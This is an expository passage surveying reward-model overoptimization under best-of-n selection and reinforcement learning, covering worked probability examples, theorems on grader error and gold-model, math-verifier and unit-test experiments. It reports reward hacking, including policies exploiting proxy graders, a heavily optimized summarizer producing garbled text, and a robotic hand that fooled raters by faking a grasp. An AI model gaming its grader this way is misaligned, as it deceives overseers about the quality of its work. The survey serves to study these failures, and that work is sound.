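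Light-tailed grader errors are not enough to protect quality if the errors depend on true quality, even when the grader has no overall bias. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the grader scores answers exactly right if they are more than one standard deviation from the mean. For the answers in between, it adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors. Scores above 6 come from these answers more than a million times as often as from answers that are actually that good.

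In this case, the limit of true quality is one standard deviation above average, because the better answers in the noisy group need a smaller error to reach the top. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give the limit as zero, but their point still holds, since quality would grow without limit with independent noise of the same size.

### A worked example with a peak

A grader that handles ordinary answers well and overrates a few strange ones can produce a rise followed by a fall. Suppose a base policy writes three kinds of answer to a question:

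- wrong answers, with probability 0.699 and a score of 0;
- correct answers, with probability 0.3 and a score of 1;
- a worthless exploit, with probability 0.001 and a score of 2.

Best-of-n returns a correct answer if no draw is the exploit and at least one is correct. The chance that no draw is the exploit is 0.999^n, and the chance that every draw is an ordinary wrong answer is 0.699^n. The chance of returning a correct answer is therefore 0.999^n − 0.699^n.

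| Draws | Correct answer | Exploit | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 76% | 0.4% | 0.77 |
| 16 | 98% | 1.6% | 1.01 |
| 64 | 94% | 6.2% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 90% | 9.5% | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 1.63 |

Overoptimization occurs even with a grader that ranks every ordinary answer correctly and misjudges only one answer in a thousand. Accuracy peaks at 16 draws. After about 1,200, it is lower than with a single draw, while the average score continues to rise.

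The early gains come from replacing wrong answers with correct ones. They run out quickly because each extra draw cuts the chance of drawing only wrong answers by almost a third. The losses from the exploit start small and build slowly, becoming significant only when there is almost nothing left to gain.

Making the exploit rarer shrinks the decline in accuracy much more than it delays the peak. If the exploit's probability were one in a million, accuracy would peak at about 36 draws instead of 16, but it would still be 99.9% at 1,000 draws. Knowing only that quality has passed its peak is therefore not enough to judge whether the decline is serious.

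With unlimited draws, quality depends only on how good the top-scoring answer is. If that answer is wrong, accuracy ends at zero, no matter how well the grader ranks the others. The example supports the claim that harder search eventually lowers quality, provided that the base policy can produce a wrong answer that the grader scores highest.

### How many turning points there can be

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, try to show that a simple shape like this one is general. They replace each score with its percentile among the base policy's answers, which leaves the winning answer unchanged. They let true reward be any bounded, non-negative function of that percentile. According to their theorem, average true reward then either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once.

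This leaves four possible patterns:

- true reward improves at every n;
- it rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking;
- it falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking;
- it declines from the start.

In the second pattern, they call the best value of n the hacking threshold. The Gaussian model follows the first pattern, and the worked example follows the second. A grader that consistently scored wrong answers above right ones would produce the fourth.

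Khalaf and colleagues title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but that name overstates the result. The theorem describes four possible shapes of the curve, and one of them is steady improvement, so it doesn't show that quality must fall.

The theorem is also too broad as stated. If a hundredth of the exploit's probability in the worked example belonged instead to excellent answers with an even higher score, the chance of a good answer would climb to 98% at 16 draws, drop below 6% near 5,000, and pass 99% by a million. The curve would have two turning points, even though the example meets the theorem's conditions if scores vary slightly within each group. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true quality, plotted against score, has at most one peak or trough. Without such a condition, a developer who has found one peak can't rule out another at higher n.

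### Graders that are accurate on average

Developers usually know how accurate a grader is on typical answers, but not on rare ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how far best-of-n can fall short of a better policy that one would like to match, when only the grader's average error is known. They write ε² for the reward model's average squared error on answers from the base policy.

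The comparison depends on how readily the base policy writes what the better policy would write, which they call coverage. Their coefficient C is the average, over the better policy's answers, of how many times likelier that policy makes each answer than the base policy does. A C of 50, for example, means that the better policy's answers are typically hard to find by sampling. If true reward runs from 0 to R, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most a constant times

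R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²),

as long as n is at least a certain multiple of C × log(R/ε).

As n grows, the first part shrinks because the draws are more likely to include an answer as good as the better policy's, but the second part grows because the draws also include more answers that the grader scores wrongly. Increasing n beyond the value that balances the two weakens the guarantee.

A weaker guarantee doesn't prove that quality falls, so Huang and colleagues also construct cases, for any ε up to 1/4, in which the shortfall is at least about √(n × ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

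A rough argument shows where the square root comes from. Suppose one answer in n is an exploit, so n draws will probably include it. If the grader overrates the exploit by Δ and gets everything else right, its average squared error is Δ²/n. Setting this equal to ε² gives Δ = ε√n. With more draws, the exploit can be rarer and more overrated without changing the grader's average squared error. For a grader with an ε of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss in this worst case is about 0.02 at 4 draws, 0.08 at 64 and 0.3 at 1,000.

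The theorem shows that a small average error on ordinary answers can't by itself guarantee good results at large n, which supports the claim that harder search can lower true quality even with a grader that looks accurate. But the construction uses a different exploit for each n, so a particular system may not lose quality at the same rate. A real grader's errors may also be spread over common answers, where they do less damage.

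Huang and colleagues also prove that any method using the same draws and scores loses at least ¼ × √(C × ε²) in the worst case. This lower bound doesn't depend on n, and they describe another selection method whose guarantee comes within a constant factor of it and doesn't weaken as n grows. Some of the possible loss therefore comes from the grader however one uses the scores, but the part that grows with n comes from taking the argmax. This partly supports Turner's view that the design is at fault as well as the grader.

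Best-of-n comes close to the limit when no answer is many times more likely under the better policy than under the base policy. In general, its loss falls more slowly as the grader improves. Even with the best n, its worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so an error eight times smaller reduces the loss by a factor of four.

### Counting wins instead of averaging quality

Block later helped challenge this verdict in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which argues that average true reward and squared error are often the wrong measures. Developers train most reward models on pairs of answers, so there may be no meaningful number for how good an answer is. Multiplying all of a grader's scores by ten also changes its squared error, although best-of-n returns the same answers.

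Output quality here means win rate, the chance that an output beats a fresh draw from the base policy, with ties counting as half. The grader's error rate, η, is roughly the chance that it picks the wrong winner between two of the base policy's answers. Best-of-n's win rate is then lower than a better policy's by at most the sum of two terms. The first is a constant times n × η × log(1/η), and the second reflects the part of the better policy that n draws can't reproduce.

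The first term follows from the n × p bound, because mistakes that affect a share η of comparisons before selection can affect at most n × η of them afterwards. A grader that gets one comparison in a thousand wrong could therefore lower best-of-64's performance by up to 6.4 percentage points through this term. If it gets one in ten wrong, the bound is uninformative at 10 or more draws.

Sriraman and Block also prove that no other method based on the same draws and scores can do better in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore close to optimal for win rate, whereas it was not for average reward. The difference comes from rare answers that the grader badly misjudges. An exploit that appears in 1% of outputs can lower the win rate by at most one percentage point, however bad it is, but it can reduce average quality by much more.

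Changing the measure doesn't remove the danger of large n, because the term n × η still grows. Meanwhile, the possible gains soon level off. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats the base policy at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 80% for 4 draws and 98.5% for 64. Beyond 64 draws, that limit can rise by only about 1.5 percentage points, while the chance of returning a rare exploit can still double each time n doubles.

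Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot, where a bad answer usually wastes a little of the user's time. It suits Turner's agents less well, because a plan that is slightly worse than average and a plan that ends in disaster both count as one loss. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a low rate of wrong comparisons doesn't guarantee a small drop in average quality.

### How much a better grader helps

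The most contested part of Turner's warning is that a better grader doesn't solve the problem, and the mathematics partly supports both sides. If n stays fixed, the losses from grading errors shrink towards zero as the grader improves. Halving ε allows four times as many draws for the same worst-case loss of average quality, and halving η allows about twice as many for the same loss of win rate. But with unlimited draws, a single worthless answer with the top score is still enough to spoil the result.

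The decline matters in practice only if it starts at a value of n that someone would use. An exploit with a probability of 10^−12 has virtually no effect on best-of-64. In that case a grader can meet Shah's standard of being robust rather than perfect, even though Turner is right about the limit.

All these calculations assume a fixed base policy that hasn't been trained against the grader. Huang and colleagues, like Sriraman and Block, measure the grader's error on that policy's own answers, so their guarantees don't carry over to a generator later trained to score well. In the worked example, if training raised the exploit's probability from 0.1% to 5%, with the increase taken from wrong answers, best-of-16 would return a correct answer 44% of the time instead of 98%.

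## Experiments with a model standing in for human judgement

The mathematics alone can't determine which shape the curve takes in practice, because that depends on the errors real graders make. To find out, researchers have to judge the selected answers with something more reliable than the grader that selected them. The earliest results came from human raters, who are the obvious choice.

### Results from human raters

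Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then used reinforcement learning to optimize several summarizers to different degrees against an early version of the reward model, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually higher reward model scores went with lower human approval.

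One heavily optimized summarizer, with a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, put the phrases "negatively effecting" and "want change this" into sampled summaries of unrelated posts about gymnastics, an office computer and old scars. The summaries were long and garbled, though the gist of each post was still recognizable. Best-of-n would need about 10^109 draws to reach the same KL divergence from the base policy.

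The same project tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 draws. One of the graders was ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Human approval peaked sooner with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a much lower level. This is early evidence that a worse grader fails after less optimization.

The reward models also had flaws. When people edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. A smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter reward model usually gave a higher score to a good summary with a pointless "What should I do?" added at the end. The larger model was better overall and mostly avoided that mistake, but it was worse at recognizing that giving a post's title twice is no better than giving it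 once.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) shows how much selection can help before any decline sets in. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, while the version trained by reinforcement learning won 58% of the time. The highest possible win rate for best-of-64 is 98.5%, so selection captured only part of the possible gain, though disagreement among raters explains some of the shortfall. The project drew at most 64 answers and chose n to use computing power efficiently, so it was not looking for the n at which performance peaks.

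Tracing the whole curve with human raters is expensive. Results at neighboring values of n differ only slightly, so each point needs many judgements, and each grader's curve needs many points.

### A gold model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgement by using a model instead, in the founding study of this line of work. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on real human preferences, and defined its scores as the true reward. Because this "gold model" could score any number of answers without further human judgements, they could measure true reward at every n.

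The experiment ran as follows:

1. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one.
3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those labels from 90,000 of the pairs. These were the proxies.
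4. The language model wrote many new answers to each question, and a proxy picked the one it scored highest.
5. The gold model scored the proxy's pick.

The researchers set the average gold score of an unselected answer to zero, so a positive score means selection helped. They repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n.

As selection against a proxy became stronger, gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The fall in gold reward makes this a case of overoptimization and not just the optimizer's curse.

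### The fitted curve

For best-of-n, a simple formula described the average gold reward well:

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each proxy. When d is small, the formula is close to R = αd, so α is the gain in true reward per unit of d at the start. The constant β measures how quickly that gain runs out. If β were zero, true reward would rise forever.

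Multiplying out gives R = αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/2β, where R reaches its maximum of α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mislabels α/2β, the position of the maximum, as the maximum score.) R returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the value of d at the peak. Since KL divergence is d², the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

Quadrupling the divergence in best-of-n requires far more draws, because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, which put the peak at 4 nats.

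| Draws | KL divergence in nats | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

With these numbers, a developer who stopped between 64 and 1,000 draws would lose at most 5% of the best possible gain. Too many draws do reduce the gain, but the loss becomes serious only at tens of thousands of draws.

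A curve with two adjustable constants can fit many shapes, so a good fit to existing data is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues therefore chose their formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it by running best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and its predictions held up. They had less success fitting the proxy's own score, which grew roughly in proportion to d but not closely enough for a straight line to fit.

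Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, R = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). This formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

### What makes the decline smaller

Larger proxies did better. As the proxy grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly, and the researchers could predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size. This is the study's best evidence for the view that weak graders are the problem. But the improvement was gradual, roughly logarithmic in the proxy's size, and no proxy reached a β of zero.

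More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. With more, the gold reward rose and its decline shrank, though less regularly than when the proxy was made larger. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

Surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimize more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection. But gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical.

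Turner expects an actor to find more of the grader's mistakes as it gets better at planning, and this result shows no sign of that. The objection is weak, however, because the study compared only two policy sizes, and in best-of-n the policy writes its answers without reference to the grader, so there is little reason to expect a larger policy to exploit the grader more. The reinforcement learning runs are more relevant because those policies trained against the proxy, and the larger policy didn't exploit it more there either.

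Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same increase in proxy score, so 10 nats of training and 10 nats of best-of-n are different amounts of optimization. Reinforcement learning also took more KL divergence to improve the answers and then to make them worse. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and eventually reached a higher peak gold score. This counts against the idea that training on a grader is inherently much worse than filtering with it, at least for models of this size.

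Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point did not help in these runs. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues sorted the possible causes of a decline in true reward using a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who divide the effects of Goodhart's law into four kinds.

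Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which selection favors answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. Independent, bell-shaped errors slow the gains in gold reward without reversing them, so they can't explain its fall by themselves. The researchers attribute the difference between α and the steeper slope of the proxy's own score to regressional Goodhart.

**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when selection reaches answers unlike any the grader learned from. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy would learn to reward length, and hard selection would then find answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. The researchers think this kind is the main cause of the decline, and therefore of β. If so, the fall in β with proxy size means that larger proxies score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

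Causal Goodhart involves a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length would then give longer answers that aren't more informative. In these experiments, this effect would look much the same as noise.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The researchers did not expect any because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They added that more capable systems might one day manipulate the proxy, and that the fitted formulas could then stop holding.

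Turner warns mostly about adversarial cases, where something tries to fool the grader, as when evaluation-child exploits his mother's ratings. The gold-model experiments can't confirm or refute that part of the argument, but they show that quality can fall even when nothing is trying to fool the grader. This supports the more modest claim that harder search eventually lowers true quality.

### Whether the fall has a floor

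Taken literally, R = d(α − βd) implies that as d grows, true reward falls below its starting level and continues towards minus infinity. Gao and colleagues accept this reading and describe the eventual loss as unbounded.

Some error models predict less harm from extreme selection. When a grader's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, true reward falls back to the base policy's average but no lower. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a model with a similar floor, in which each possible answer's quality is drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution. Because the qualities are independent, comparisons give no information about answers outside the compared set, and choosing one of those answers is on average no better or worse than picking at random. In that model, a grader that wrongly favors unfamiliar answers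 loses the gain from selection but does no further damage.

The best-of-n formula puts no lower limit on true reward, so it can't hold for an unlimited number of draws. As the number of draws grows, true reward settles at the quality of the answer that scores highest. The formula therefore describes only the measured range.

The measured range also provides little evidence about curves falling below the starting level of zero. Under the formula, a curve falls below zero within 60,000 draws only if it peaks by about 32 draws. A curve that peaked later would still be above zero at the end of the experiment, and the data could not show whether it would level off or keep falling.

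The human-rated summaries suggest that training, at least, can push quality below the floor, since the heavily optimized summarizer's garbled text is surely worse than what the model wrote before that training. Independent errors can't cause this, so the grader's errors must have depended on the content of the summaries. Best-of-n is much less exposed to such damage because n × p limits how often it can return any given kind of text.

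### Repeating the design with newer models

Later studies have found the same rise and fall, but not in every run. In 2025, Khalaf and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model called AlpacaRM, trained on human preferences, and proxies of only 44 million parameters. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, corrupting a quarter of the labels in some cases, and used them to select from up to 12,600 answers per question. True reward rose and then fell in some runs. In others, the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, and the best choice was not to select at all.

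The best n therefore depends on the grader, and can be as low as one. A simpler test in the same paper gives some idea of how early the losses can matter. The researchers made a grader that was exactly right except for the answers it ranked in its top 5%, where they reversed the relation between score and quality. From about 50 draws, a gentler rule that sometimes passed over the top scorer achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. Developers do use n in this range, but this grader was designed to be wrong about the top-ranked answers, where errors harm best-of-n most.

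Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version of the study. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, which came from a different family of models, had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new questions with up to 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any n up to 8,192. They plotted the curves but didn't list the n at which each one peaked, and a recorded maximum is a true peak only if the curve turned down before n reached 8,192, so the study is better evidence of how high gold reward can go than of where it starts to fall.

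The height grew very slowly with the number of comparisons M, roughly in proportion to the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for growth in proportion to M. A formula using plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than that for the square root.

Their theory explains both square roots. If true quality follows a bell curve with spread σ, no selection method with a KL divergence of K can gain more than σ√(2K) on average, however good its grader. This limit accounts for the early part of the 2022 curve, where the gain is proportional to d. The data impose a second limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and the lower of the two limits applies.

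Beyond a certain divergence, then, harder selection can't help without more comparisons. In this theory, the number of draws worth making grows with the number of comparisons, M, at a rate between the square root of M and M itself. A developer who keeps doubling n without adding data can eventually expect no gain and a greater risk of overoptimization. Adding data raises the divergence limit only slowly. For large M, doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

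This supports both sides of the dispute over better graders. More data makes harder selection worthwhile, as Shah would expect, but each further improvement takes far more data than the last. The theory also assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', whereas real reward models can generalize from answers they have seen to similar ones. For four questions the researchers examined, the gold scores did not follow a bell curve closely either, but the predicted trend still fitted.

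The same pattern appears in systems with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Many runs with a loose limit on this divergence did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in d, the shape that describes best-of-n, both fitted the results, so the exact formula is less well established than the rise and fall.

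In that study, smaller language models overoptimized more, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the policy's size made no difference. But the findings may be compatible, because these methods use the language model itself as an implicit reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger grader. The result fits equally well with the finding that larger graders are less prone to overoptimization.

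### Whether accuracy predicts robustness

Developers would like to know in advance whether a grader will stay reliable when it is used to select the best of many outputs. The easiest test is to measure how often it agrees with held-out preferences. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size or amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this.

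Newer results are less encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examined graders that write out their judgement as text, using reinforcement learning and a learned gold model. Graders that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed test sets than those that answered at once, but they usually produced worse policies when used for training. Partly trained graders sometimes worked better than fully trained ones. Larger graders helped, even when they were bigger than the policy being trained, but accuracy on familiar kinds of answers did not by itself predict the outcome. Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear relation between accuracy and final quality among models of the same size.

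Both studies involve training, so they don't settle the question for best-of-n. But their results are consistent with the theoretical result that a low average error on ordinary answers can't guarantee good performance under heavy selection. A developer who chooses n based on a grader's test accuracy could easily choose a poor value.

### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model is still a reward model and makes mistakes. The 2022 experiment included the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected at several values of n.

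| Draws | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly marked the tornado down, but it scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the riddle's answer. According to the gold scores, 30,000 draws gave a better result than 10, though anyone who knew the riddle would say the opposite. The experiment can therefore record a failure as a success, although one question can't show how common such errors are.

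The problem is worst when the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake. In the 2022 study, both were GPT-3 models, and the proxy learned to score quality only from the gold model's labels. If both overrated confident padding, selection would produce more padding and the measured true reward would go up. Gao and colleagues list this correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human raters. Using a gold model from another family, as Aouad and colleagues did, probably reduces the overlap, but models trained on similar text may still share some biases.

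The gold model can also overstate the decline because it has quirks of its own. A proxy that fails to copy them will lose gold reward for answers that people would like just as well. Hard selection also brings up strange answers that the gold model may be no better at judging than the proxy. The measured decline could therefore be too large or too small. The human ratings of summaries are the main reason to trust its general shape, and the most severe test using those ratings was with reinforcement learning.

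Human judgement is also imperfect. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers comparing the same summaries agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues had their system cite sources because raters would otherwise have struggled to check its facts. Such errors matter to Turner's argument that even a panel of thoughtful people would overrate some plans. Experiments with a gold model can't test that claim, because they treat the model's scores as true by definition.

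Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback. The hand fooled the people rating it by appearing to grasp a ball without grasping it. A gold model trained on those ratings would have scored the fake grasp as a success, and an experiment that used it would have shown true reward going up.

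## Experiments in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked

Researchers don't need a gold model for mathematics problems with known answers. They can have a learned grader pick one of n solutions, compare that solution's final number with an answer key, and count the matches. The grader has no access to the key, so the count measures true reward without relying on another model's judgement. However, a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still counts as correct.

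### An early peak at 400 solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues ran this experiment at OpenAI a year before Turner's warning and reported it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected 8,500 word problems, known as GSM8K, that a bright middle school student should be able to solve in two to eight steps. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on worked solutions, solved about 21% of the test problems on its own.

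They then trained a verifier:

1. The fine-tuned model, acting as generator, wrote 100 solutions to each training problem.
2. A program marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone.
3. A separate model learned to predict those marks from the problem and the solution.

For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest. With the verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

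In Cobbe and colleagues' experiment, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They suggested that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search. The generator had not learned from the verifier, so only the step of picking the highest-scoring solution favored the verifier's mistakes. Turner's "de facto" wording would predict this decline.

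They suggested this explanation but did not report examining the winning solutions. Two details of the experiment make it plausible. The verifier had trained on 100 solutions per problem, so a search over many more would turn up rarer kinds of solutions than its training data did. The verifier also worked well even when it was much smaller than the generator, which led the researchers to suspect that it often relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

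Choosing the final answer by a vote among the top-ranked solutions raised accuracy further. With 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200, a vote among about the top 30. A single wrong solution with an inflated score can win under best-of-n, but its answer can win a vote among 30 only if other solutions reach the same wrong number. Correct solutions reach the same number even when their steps differ.

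A smaller experiment on MATH, a harder set of problems, produced a similar curve. The LessWrong post *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* describes training a classifier to distinguish reasoning that led to right answers from reasoning that led to wrong ones, and using it to choose among a weak model's solutions to new problems. As n grew, accuracy "often goes up, and then down". The classifier was trained on the same kind of problem, so unfamiliar subject matter can't explain the fall. But the author calls these quick results, and "often" implies that some combinations of models showed no decline.

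### A stronger grader and 1,860 solutions

Two years after the GSM8K study, another OpenAI team sampled many more solutions per problem and did not report a peak in accuracy. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used a model based on GPT-4 to generate 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Their best grader chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems.

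That grader was a process reward model. People had labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the model learned from these labels to predict whether each step was correct. A solution's score is the product of the predicted probabilities, so a single step that looks wrong can greatly lower the score. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, but if one of them drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.06.

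The team compared the process reward model with a grader trained using only final answers, as the GSM8K verifier was. The process reward model did better at every n, and its lead grew with n. It regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the generator solved only a few percent of the time.

Its training data is directly relevant to Turner's argument. The team mostly asked people to label "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current grader rated highly even though they reached a wrong answer. Best-of-n would have returned these solutions by mistake. The team collected them in ten rounds and retrained the grader between rounds, whereas Byrnes had a fixed grader in mind.

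The benefit of the repeated correction is less clear. In a smaller experiment, choosing convincing wrong solutions made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. But retraining, during data collection, the model that chose the solutions made the process unstable and did not produce better graders.

Cleaner labels also improved the graders. Among small graders trained on the same solutions, those that learned from step labels did best, followed by those that learned from the large model's label for the whole solution, then those that learned from an automatic check of the final answer. The automatic check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck, so the grader learns to accept some bad reasoning.

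The two OpenAI studies used different problems, generators, graders and labels, so comparing them can't identify which difference prevented a visible decline in the later one. The later search also applied only moderately more optimization. By the usual formula, 400 draws correspond to a KL divergence of at most 5.0 nats and 1,860 draws to at most 6.5, so a peak at a somewhat larger number of draws would have gone unseen.

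### Levelling off and falling

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. Coverage is the accuracy a perfect grader would achieve.

On 128 MATH problems, the coverage of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the share of problems with at least one correct solution) rose from 82.9% with 100 solutions to 98.4% with 10,000. Accuracy barely rose over the same range when the final answer was chosen by a majority vote, a reward model, or a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest improvement among the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%, or about one extra problem. The reward model ranked highly for reasoning on a public leaderboard, so leaderboard accuracy again did little to predict performance under heavy selection.

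Correct answers usually came from valid reasoning that a grader could recognize, even on problems the model rarely solved. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that reached the listed answer and found valid reasoning in 96 of them.

An accuracy curve that levels off means that extra draws are wasted, while a falling curve means that they do harm. Which of these happens depends on the grader's very highest scores. Let c(u) be the chance that a solution is correct, given that it scores higher than a fraction u of the generator's solutions. Selection makes such a solution n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before, so the accuracy of best-of-n is

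∫₀¹ c(u) × n × u^(n−1) du.

As n grows, the selected solutions tend to come from closer to the top of the ranking. With 100 draws, half of them come from the top 0.7% of solutions. If the probability of being correct, c(u), keeps rising there, accuracy keeps improving, and if it is constant, accuracy levels off. Accuracy falls only if the highest-scoring solutions are less often correct than those just below them.

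The table compares two hypothetical graders on one problem. For both graders, among the bottom 90% of solutions by score, 25% are correct. For the first grader, 60% of solutions are correct at every score level in the top 10%. The second grader differs only in the top 0.1%, where 20% of solutions are correct.

| Draws | At least one correct | First grader's choice correct | Second grader's choice correct |
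|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 47.8% | 47.4% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 60.0% | 56.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 60.0% | 34.7% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 60.0% | 20.0% |

The graders are almost impossible to tell apart at 10 draws. A test on randomly chosen solutions would not distinguish them either, because they differ on only one solution in a thousand.

The plateau that Brown and colleagues found with a reward model is therefore at most the optimizer's curse, not overoptimization. A majority vote, by contrast, levels off because with enough draws it settles on the generator's most common answer. Rare solutions can't change the result, which protects the vote from rare exploits but also prevents it from selecting a rare correct answer.

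Average accuracy can also stay flat while the grader picks worse answers to some problems, if gains on other problems offset the losses.

### Unit tests as graders

Programmers already grade code without a learned model, using unit tests that run a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Brown and colleagues used such tests on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The share of bugs that a DeepSeek model fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

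Those tests served as both the grader and the measure of true reward, so a wrong fix that passed them would count as a success. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, separated the two roles. They used the original tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, to decide which programs to accept, and a much larger set of tests to decide which accepted programs were correct. In one task, a program had to keep only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

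Their system keeps trying until a program passes. Suppose that one attempt at a task gives a correct program with probability p and a wrong program that passes with probability q, and that no correct program fails the tests. Whichever attempt ends the search, the accepted program is correct with probability p/(p + q). The chance of having found a correct program within K attempts is therefore

p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^K).

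Accuracy rises with K towards p/(p + q) and never falls. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, for example, accuracy can't exceed 75%, however many attempts are made. More computing power raises the chance of finding a program that passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

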